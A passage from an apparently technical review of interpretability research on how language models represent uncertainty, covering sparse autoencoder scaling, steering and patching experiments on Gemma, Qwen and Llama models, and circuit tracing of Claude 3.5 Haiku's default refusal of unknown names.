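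Feature splitting could make a larger dictionary worse for finding a general uncertainty signal. A small dictionary might have a single feature for "unsure", which a larger one replaces with features for being unsure about dates, people or chemical formulas. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across types of name. A search like theirs would reject all the narrower features and might find nothing in the larger dictionary.

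In Goodfire's experience, narrow dictionaries are better for steering, while classification probably benefits from broad ones. The best dictionary size for finding an uncertainty signal may therefore differ from the best size for changing it.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the general feature's inputs, because the SAE can then use fewer features at once. In the previous section's toy example, the SAE represented an obscure film, (1.5, 2.0), with a film feature and an unfamiliar-name feature, at a loss of 0.40. A single feature for obscure films, with direction (0.6, 0.8), would reconstruct the same vector exactly at a strength of 2.5. With only that feature active, the loss would fall to 0.20.

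The unfamiliar-name feature would then still activate on obscure players and cities, but not on obscure films. It would look like a good uncertainty feature with unexplained gaps. A researcher who tested it only on players would not see the gaps, and one who used it to flag unreliable answers would miss every one about a film. A larger dictionary has more room for specific features of this kind, so the general feature could have more gaps.

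### Confidence as a matter of degree

The concepts discussed so far are either present or absent, but confidence comes in degrees. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses what SAEs do with continuous quantities. A feature manifold is a quantity that the model represents as a curve or surface in its activations rather than as a single direction. An SAE can approximate a curve with many features, each covering a short stretch. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added features, until there were dozens.

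This could waste much of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a choice of how many features to spend on each thing in the data. They assume that the i-th most common thing has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that spending n features on it reduces its error to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of things the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N, the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, the SAE gains more by covering common manifolds in finer detail than by learning rare concepts, and the number it discovers grows only as

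$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million dictionary entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the values of α and β for a real model.

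Whether this applies to confidence depends on the shape confidence takes in the activations. The simplest possibility is a straight line, where the direction stays the same and the length increases with confidence. One feature can represent that, because a feature has a strength as well as a direction. Michaud and colleagues found that when they let the points' distance from the centre vary, SAEs stopped using extra features early on.

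The model could instead represent confidence along a curve. Suppose the curve is a quarter circle from (1, 0) for a pure guess to (0, 1) for certainty, with all levels equally common. If the SAE uses one feature at a time, the average squared error is about 0.18 with one feature, 0.05 with two and 0.013 with four. Each doubling cuts the error by a factor of nearly four, which corresponds to a β of about 2. Confidence alone would probably not use up a dictionary's features, because a few would describe it well. Manifolds with many dimensions are more likely to inflate the count, because their error falls more slowly as features are added.

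Even a few features would complicate the search. One might respond to confidence around 20% and another to confidence around 50%, and neither would separate all the sure answers from all the unsure ones. A linear probe could still separate them in this example, because the second coordinate rises steadily with confidence. So a linear probe's success doesn't prove that an SAE will find a single uncertainty feature.

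A model may also represent uncertainty through how strongly its features activate. Templeton and colleagues found that many of their features respond to less relevant text when weakly active, and one explanation they briefly offer is that a feature's strength represents the model's confidence that the concept is present. If answers work the same way, a weakly active "Paris" feature would mean that the model has low confidence in Paris. A dictionary of any size would then have no separate uncertainty feature, though a classifier could still read the strengths of the competing answers.

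### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of these dictionaries come from models with undisclosed or ordinary architectures, but DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, called experts. An SAE trained inside one expert would learn only from the tokens sent to that expert, and covering a layer with hundreds of experts would take hundreds of SAEs.

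An SAE on the residual stream avoids this problem. Every token's residual stream vector has the same number of dimensions, whichever experts process the token. The experts add their outputs to that vector, and the router takes it as input. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that routing depends on several features at once and that probes on SAE features can recover the router's probabilities. A residual stream SAE can therefore capture information about which experts the model will use as well as what earlier experts have added.

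A mixture-of-experts model may have more than one uncertainty signal. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses SAEs to argue that experts have narrow specialities that people can interpret, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats whole experts as the units to interpret. If specialised experts each wrote uncertainty in their own direction, the residual stream would contain many separate signals. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model carries over to Kimi K2 Thinking.

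### One signal or many

A small dictionary may be enough, because a general uncertainty signal would be very common. A model that has learned to decline questions it can't answer needs to do this on any subject, and a shared signal would be an efficient way. Ferrando and colleagues found their unknown-name feature, which worked for players, films, cities and songs, in a dictionary with only 16,384 features per layer. If a frontier-size model has a similar signal, any of the million-feature dictionaries is probably large enough to contain it.

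The main evidence for many signals comes from two earlier results. Srey and colleagues' probes did much worse when the question format changed, and no single feature in GPT-2 Small performed nearly as well as a linear probe. We would expect both results if models represented doubt about chemistry and doubt about football as different directions. But the probes may have learned shortcuts even if a general signal was available, and GPT-2 Small may be too weak to have much of a signal.

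This makes a large difference under Templeton and colleagues' rule. As an illustration, suppose the model is noticeably unsure on one in every thousand tokens of the SAE's training text, and the signal splits evenly by topic.

| Number of separate signals | Each one is active once in | Live features for an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million tokens | 1 million |
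| 10,000 | 10 million tokens | 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 billion tokens | 1 billion |

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries could cover about 10,000 separate signals. If there were a million, these dictionaries would miss nearly all of them, and even with a large enough dictionary, the researcher would have to combine a huge number of features. The rule behind these estimates comes from concrete words such as "lead" and "Paris", so it may not hold for an abstract concept like uncertainty.

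The text an SAE is trained on may matter as much as its number of features. Templeton and colleagues did not train their SAEs on any text in a chatbot's question-and-answer format. If the model computes its uncertainty mainly when it is about to answer a user, the signal would be much rarer in their data than in real use. Goodfire trained its Llama SAE on chat conversations and its R1 SAEs on reasoning, so those dictionaries may be better places to look, even if they are much smaller.

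Both sides may be right about different signals. Recognising names is a general task that the model performs constantly, so a modest dictionary probably includes a feature for it. Recognising that it lacks a particular fact about a familiar person is more specific, and a single feature is much less likely to cover it. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to do this with Karpathy.

### An experiment to tell them apart

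Llama 3.3 70B would be a good model for a test, because it is large, has open weights and isn't a mixture of experts. A team would ask it questions on, say, 50 topics and sample several answers to each. The team would label a question "unsure" if the answers differ in meaning and "sure" if they agree, and keep only right answers so that uncertainty doesn't get mixed up with error. Each topic would need equal numbers of both kinds of question, so that the topic can't be used to predict the label.

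Before training any SAEs, the team should train an ordinary linear probe on 25 of the topics and test it on the other 25. If the probe fails on the new topics even with plenty of training data, there is probably no general linear signal for an SAE to find. Running this test first could save most of the cost.

If the probe succeeds, the team would train SAEs with roughly 16,000, 130,000, 1 million and 8 million features on the same activations, including chat text. In each dictionary it would choose the best single feature on the first 25 topics and test it on the rest. It would then count how many features a classifier needs to come within 0.02 of the probe's AUROC. The possibilities predict different results:

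- If there is one general direction, a single feature in the smallest dictionary should come close to the probe on new topics. It may get worse in the larger dictionaries as it splits or develops gaps.
- If the signal is split by topic, the best feature should be near chance on new topics, and each added topic should require more features.
- If confidence lies on a curve, several features should work on all topics, but each should respond only to a particular range of confidence.
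- If the SAEs leave the signal out, no small group of features should do well, while a probe on the reconstruction error should.

The results could be mixed. For example, a general feature might respond normally on most topics but, because of absorption, not at all on a few. Plotting the best feature's score for each topic would show this.

An easier search, which nobody seems to have published, would use the R1 SAEs that Goodfire has released, along with its databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly. A researcher could look for features that respond just before R1 gives up on an answer or changes it, then check on new questions whether those features predict disagreement among R1's sampled answers. A success would be the first uncertainty feature reported in a model of that size. A failure would be less informative, since there are only two SAEs and the signal could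 be in a layer they don't cover.

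## Steering and patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

Researchers change a model's activations and check whether its output changes, because finding a signal with a probe or a sparse autoencoder doesn't show that the model uses it. Most of these experiments measure verbal confidence or decisions to abstain, because both are easy to observe. The largest model in the published work on confidence seems to be Llama 3.3 70B.

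### How an intervention tests a signal

Suppose someone asks a model what a hare's nest is called, and it correctly answers "form". In a second prompt, they show the model the question and its answer, followed by a newline, and ask how confident it is. The model picks "Almost certain" from ten labels, the lowest of which is "No chance".

A probe might predict that label from the activations at the newline. The model may read those activations when it chooses the label. But it may also ignore them and work out its confidence from the question and answer once the request arrives. The probe would then have found a by-product, such as the fact that hares are a familiar subject. Researchers use several interventions to tell these cases apart:

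- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations at the newline. If the direction points towards low confidence and the model uses it, the rating for "form" should fall.
- **Patching** often starts by damaging the input. The researchers blank out the word "form", so that the model can't judge it, and then restore the original activation at the newline only. If the rating recovers, that activation contains enough information to produce it.
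- **Ablation** removes information, for example by replacing the activation at the newline with an average over many questions. If the rating changes, the model needed something that was there.
- **Swapping** replaces the activation at the newline with one from another question, such as one where the model chose "No chance". The hare question and the answer "form" stay in the prompt, so a lower rating must come from the new activation.

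Steering and patching test whether a signal is sufficient to change the output, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Steering hard enough in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so researchers repeat the intervention at a control position where it should have no effect. An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal, because a backup mechanism may have taken over.

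### When Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues used all four methods to test whether a model works out its verbal confidence only when prompted for it, or whether it evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it later.

The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the model produces its rating from the activations at the colon. The newline after the answer comes before any mention of confidence, and a transformer's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. If the activations at the newline control the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before it was asked for a rating.

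For steering, the researchers took the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

All 50 answers were correct, so v is a direction for confidence rather than correctness. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector and added or subtracted two or five times that amount. Steering at the newline changed the ratings most at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, and steering at the final colon changed them most at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline or at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

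These pushes are only 6% to 15% of the vector's length, while Ferrando and colleagues steered their entity features with about twice its length. The results are therefore much better evidence that the direction matters at roughly its normal strength. The larger push moved the activations slightly outside the natural range, with a cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.993, compared with at least 0.998 for about 95% of natural pairs. But the same push moved the activations at the next token just as far without changing the rating, so general disruption can't explain the effect.

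The patching experiment used 200 answers with high ratings. Blanking out the answer reduced confidence to the lowest class, and restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the loss. If the rating for "form" had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a recovery of that size would raise it to about 0.27. Restoring the next token recovered nothing. Ablating the newline partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25.

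The swap is the most convincing of these experiments. The activations at the newline contain information about the question's topic, such as hares, as well as about confidence, so swapping in an activation from another question might change the rating for reasons unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for this by swapping activations between questions with similar ratings. Compared with those swaps, activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence answers. The effect peaked at layer 26.

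### How the signal reaches the rating

To trace how information from the answer reaches the rating, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular token positions. They used a short prompt that asks for a single digit soon after the answer. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21%, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak at layers 22 to 28. This suggests that the information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

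In the longer prompt, which lists all ten labels, stopping the final colon from reading the newline had no effect. More than a hundred tokens lie between the two, and some of them probably pass the information on. When the researchers stopped every later token from reading the last token of the answer, half of the ratings changed. When they let only the newline read it, 20% changed. But stopping every later token from reading the newline also changed only 20%. The newline is therefore an important route for the information, but other routes can largely replace it.

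The experiments rule out the idea that Gemma computes its confidence from scratch at the final colon. They are less conclusive about whether it evaluates every answer automatically. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which may suggest that an evaluation is coming. The model might not compute the same signal in an ordinary conversation.

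### Checks on two other models

Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, although steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma. The results also held for Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions.

In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping at the newline changed the model's confidence, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control token. Probes could also read the confidence from the written reasoning, and did so better towards the end. The final colon can probably get the information from that reasoning when the newline is ablated. This matters for frontier-size reasoning models, because a signal stored in many places is hard to remove even though probes can read it easily.

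Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few uncertain cases to study. Swaps mostly worked in one direction, raising low confidence ratings.

### Confidence in the answer or willingness to commit to it

The newline explained 38% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence beyond what token probabilities explained, but this is probably an underestimate. With a better-tuned regression, the newline alone explained about 75%, or roughly 65% after subtracting the 10% that token probabilities explain. The token just before the answer explained only about 20%.

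The extra information may be about whether the model will commit to its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. A separate prompt then asked them to either commit to the answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or say "I don't know". Across eight models, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

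Some of that gap would appear even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness, because a model might abstain whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

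In Gemma 4 31B, access to the activations also helped a great deal in predicting whether the model would abstain, but hardly helped in predicting whether its answer was correct. At the position right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, no better than a combination of the model's token probabilities and stated confidence. Steering along a direction for verbal confidence changed how often the model abstained.

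In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining, so a strong effect on abstention is not very surprising.

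Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50%, and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. The model answered many more questions, but only about half of the additional answers were right.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't fully solve this problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. On medical topics absent from training, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated at 0.94 with how concentrated its probabilities were on one option, and at 0.81 with its accuracy. It strongly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were more like the training ones,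 its confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy.

These interventions have mostly found signals of uncertainty or of willingness to commit to an answer, and have not shown that a model uses a separate correctness signal.

### Llama 3.3 70B

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* describes the largest intervention on confidence so far. Using factual multiple-choice questions, the researchers found directions in the residual stream that track how uncertain the model is between the options. They then tested the same directions when the model stated its confidence and when it could delegate the question instead of answering it.

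The directions transferred to new datasets and to both situations, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. For the hare question, a direction found from the model's probabilities for "form", "burrow" and two other options could also make it delegate. This is good evidence that the model reuses a general uncertainty signal, since a shortcut for one format would probably not transfer.

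But the researchers also found that the directions had become associated with words for abstaining. Steering may therefore have worked partly by making those words more likely, and the size of its effect doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on the signal. Ablation is a better test of that reliance, and its effects were weaker and more selective. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary.

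Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that a model has two uncertainty signals, a and b, and delegates whenever either is above 1.

- On an easy question, both are 0. Steering a up to 2 makes the model delegate, so a is sufficient.
- On a hard question, both are 2. Ablating a leaves b at 2 and the model still delegates, so a is not necessary.

A team that found signal b first would get the same results and might also think it had found the only uncertainty signal. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a team has found one such signal, but there may be others. This matters for monitoring, because a monitor that reads only signal a would miss questions on which only signal b is active.

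The model may still delegate after the ablation because it uses several signals, because later layers rebuild the removed direction, or because the ablation removed only part of a signal that spans several directions. Researchers could investigate by removing the first direction, training a new probe on what is left, removing the direction it finds, and repeating until the model stops delegating. The number of rounds would give a rough estimate of how many signals the model uses.

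*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that models have several uncertainty signals, and finds that middle layers are usually the best place to read them. It also finds that instruction tuning helps considerably, while size alone doesn't seem to help, since smaller models often do as well as larger ones.

Experiments on a smaller model suggest how training has this effect. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained only to decide whether to answer or delegate, its stated confidence also matched its uncertainty between the options more closely. Interventions changed the stated confidence but left accuracy largely intact. As in the 70-billion-parameter model, stated confidence and delegation seem to use some of the same information.

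### Components that inflate confidence

Other experiments test which parts of the model turn such a signal into a stated number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model is confidently wrong. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B and repeated part of the study on Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 99.

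The researchers took wrong answers and replaced them with correct ones before asking for the confidence. In one example, the model had called Henry Feilden an architect, and they changed this to "politician". They kept the cases where confidence fell sharply after the change. As a measure of confidence, they used the average logit (the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities) of six high numbers minus that of six low ones:

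$$L = \overline{\text{logit}}(70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99) - \overline{\text{logit}}(0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30)$$

They then estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to L. Qwen2.5 3B has 527,743 possible connections between its components, so they used gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection instead of testing them one at a time.

Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least about 70% of the effect. Keeping more connections raised this to over 85%. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of L. In Qwen2.5 3B, the main components are MLP layers in the last third of the model, and layer 30 has the largest effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a single attention head in layer 14 matters most, followed by the MLP in layer 27 and an attention head in layer 13. Most of the top components were the same across datasets.

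Zhao and colleagues next altered the top ten components while the models stated their confidence on the full datasets. They either replaced each component's output with an average or steered it away from overconfidence. The table shows the calibration error, using the best of several strengths for steering.

| Model | Dataset | Before | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
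| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.155 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 |

These large improvements don't mean that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones, so separation must have declined. The stronger steering probably made the model's confidence more uniformly low, which reduces calibration error on a dataset where the model is usually wrong.

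Rescaling the model's stated confidence also improves calibration, without changing the model's internals. Platt scaling, a standard method that uses labelled answers, reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues present their own improvement as further evidence that the components they found cause the overconfidence, and don't claim to beat such methods.

A control experiment shows that these components hardly respond to whether an answer is true. The researchers replaced "architect" with the right answer, another wording of it, a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or something unrelated ("board game"), and did the same across the PopQA cases for Qwen2.5 3B. L fell by an average of 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively. The components seem to support confidence in whatever answer the model itself gave, and any other answer lowers that confidence.

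This conclusion applies to cases the researchers selected because the correct answer had reduced confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found different components, mostly attention heads, with no overlap in the top ten. So these small models may well contain components that respond to correctness.

Earlier work had found individual neurons that regulate confidence. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described two kinds in the last MLP layer of models including GPT-2 Small, which has 0.12 billion parameters. Token frequency neurons push the predictions towards or away from common words. Entropy neurons make the residual stream vector longer in directions that have little direct effect on any token's logit. The model then divides the vector by its size, which shrinks all the logits together.

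If four tokens have logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 81%. Halving all the logits reduces this to 55% without changing the order. Entropy neurons adjust the final probabilities in this way, so they can make a model less confident without changing its top answer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the work on these neurons didn't cover where the uncertainty signal comes from.

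### From 3 to 70 billion parameters and beyond

Adding or transplanting a confidence signal has worked at every size, but removing one has given much less consistent results.

| Model | Adding or transplanting a signal | Removing a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B | Steering changed stated confidence | Large or very small effect, depending on the dataset |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Steering and swaps changed stated confidence | Disrupted stated confidence at the newline |
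| Magistral Small 24B | Patching and swaps changed stated confidence | No effect at the newline beyond the control |
| Gemma 3 27B | Steering, patching and swaps changed stated confidence | Partly disrupted stated confidence |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Steering changed delegation | Weaker and more selective effect |

These results don't establish that larger models have more backup signals, because the studies measured different behaviours and Magistral's written reasoning explains its result better than its size does. The signal's location also depends on the experiment. The newline in Gemma matters about 35% to 40% of the way through the layers, while Zhao and colleagues found most of their components in much later layers. They looked only at the position where the model states its confidence, so they may have found the last steps of the process that Kumaran and colleagues traced from the beginning.

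Larger models may also resist steering more often. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, used SAE features to push models towards irrelevant topics. Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself and returned to the question in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. That rate isn't yet a serious problem, but if such recoveries became common in much larger models, a failed steering experiment would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

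In models above 70 billion parameters, interventions on activations have targeted properties other than confidence. Goodfire, for example, steered the reasoning of Kimi K2 Thinking. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude Opus model sometimes noticed and named a concept that researchers had inserted into its activations. The Llama model did not, and the paper's author suspects that such insertions seriously disrupt its processing. Researchers may therefore have to retune the strength of an intervention for each large model.

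The evidence on confidence itself in models above 70 billion parameters comes from their behaviour. Kumaran's study included Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2 Thinking, and its four reasoning models had a median gap of 0.16 between predicting commitment and predicting correctness. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted sentences expressing confidence or doubt into models' reasoning. In open models, doubt increased delegation by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence, and by more than 60 points in the most extreme cases among DeepSeek and MiniMax models. But these changes were only slightly better targeted at problems the model couldn't solve than random changes would have been. The results suggest that very large models act on expressions of confidence, but they don't show which activations are involved.

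Repeating the newline experiment on an open model such as Kimi K2 Thinking would take little labelling. Kumaran and colleagues built their steering direction from 50 answers, using the model's own ratings as labels, and only had to check that the answers were right. Finding enough answers with low ratings may be harder. Gemma 3 27B gave only 221 low ratings in the pool for the swap experiment, and a more capable model may give fewer.

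## Circuit tracing in small models and in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have to choose a signal and a position before they can steer or patch it. Circuit tracing starts from a token the model produced and works backwards to the features that led to it, so it can reveal steps that nobody thought to test. Its main result on uncertainty comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to decline questions by default and to answer only when recognising something suppresses the refusal.

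### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on a small 18-layer model and on Haiku. It has five steps.

The first is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

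$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}a^{k}$$

Here x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

Second, the researchers fit the transcoder to a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer, and freeze both at these values. They also add back the transcoder's error at each layer as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. The result reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt.

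Freezing these parts makes the third step, computing the effects between features, fairly simple. The input to any feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where a is the strength of s and w adds up the linear paths between the two, both along the residual stream and through the frozen attention. Suppose a refusal feature has a threshold of 1. If it receives 3 from a feature for the chat format and 1 from a feature for unfamiliar names, its input is 4 and it becomes active.

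Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the fourth step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. People then manually group features with similar roles.

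The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the last step is to test the graph against the original model. Researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features and check whether other features, and the output, change as the graph predicts. Some of these checks can't fail, because the researchers hold the layers up to a chosen point at fixed values. Lindsey and colleagues note that direct effects before that point agree with the graph automatically, and they regard changes in what the model writes as the most important evidence.

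### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin, the unknown name from their sports question. In one path of the graph, features for sport push the model to name a sport, while in a competing path a group of "can't answer" features pushes it to apologise. The "can't answer" features also respond to other text in which the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information it needs.

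The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, which suggests that refusal is the default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. The model therefore seems to treat a name as unfamiliar unless other features suppress that response.

For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, which leaves little to compete with the path to "Basketball".

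Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model:

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | It sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
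| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | It still doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | It makes up an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" features | It eventually declines |

The model named a random sport for Batkin because the intervention removed the refusal without giving the model any fact about Batkin. The "known answer" features therefore seem to allow an answer rather than supply one.

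The third row shows a prediction that failed. Perhaps Jordan's "known answer" features were still suppressing the refusal, but the graph alone isn't enough to establish that. The successful interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The Karpathy result supports Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of why the model credited him with a paper he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. The researchers say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the name.

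### Features that may reduce confidence

Lindsey and colleagues also saw a different kind of feature in many graphs, which becomes active just before a particular token is likely and lowers that token's probability. When Haiku is about to name the capital of Texas, for example, one feature makes "Austin" less likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but are unsure of their exact role. They also don't know why the features are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers.

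The effect on the output could be considerable. If "Austin" has a probability of 90%, lowering only its logit by 1 reduces that to 77%. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small instead shrink all the logits together.

A similar feature for "rabbit" makes the word "rabbit" less likely but the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely, so it may affect how the model spells the word rather than how sure it is. One test would be to suppress these features on many questions and see whether the model's token probabilities become overconfident. Without such a test, these features are weak evidence of an uncertainty signal.

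### A similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B

Lindsey and colleagues present their circuit as support for Ferrando and colleagues' finding, made with SAEs, that Gemma 2 has features for known and unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature was enough to make Gemma's chat version decline a question about LeBron James, but the corresponding intervention in Haiku didn't make it refuse a question about Jordan.

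The evidence from open transcoders is weaker. One researcher ran an informal experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using public transcoders with a separate set of features for each layer. The prompts were the beginnings of sentences about the sports that Jordan and Batkin play. The researcher added the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, these features raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%.

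This experiment probably tests something different from the similar intervention on Haiku. Gemma named Jordan's sport, while Haiku named a seemingly random one. The 4,697 features presumably include some for basketball, so the experiment may have transferred a fact about Jordan instead of a signal that the name is familiar. Base models also don't refuse by default, so there is no refusal for recognition to suppress.

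A control experiment adds to the doubt. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The researcher also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names, and removing them had almost no effect.

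Results from the two models moderately support the idea that name recognition controls refusal in chat models from different developers. They provide very little evidence about how the mechanism changes with size, because Haiku's size is unpublished, the two studies used different tools, and both models are at the small end of what their developers offer. Lindsey and colleagues expect that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for judging their own knowledge.

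Several results would count against the mechanism recurring in larger models:

- The "can't answer" features of a larger chat model might be inactive until the question itself gives a reason for doubt.
- Suppressing its name-recognition features might not make it decline questions about famous people.
- It might decline to name a paper by a famous researcher whose papers it doesn't know, which would suggest that it checks for the fact as well as the name.

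The best test would trace the same questions through several sizes of one model family. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does this for the use of stored memories, rather than uncertainty, in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One type of circuit was absent from the smallest model. That model's transcoder reproduced its top prediction 98.7% of the time, so a poor transcoder doesn't explain the absence. A study of uncertainty would also need to check how well its transcoders reproduce the models' predictions.

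### How much of the model a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The graphs failed on the rest partly because the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't reproduce the model accurately. For the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, the larger model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features, and more than twice as many features were active on each token.

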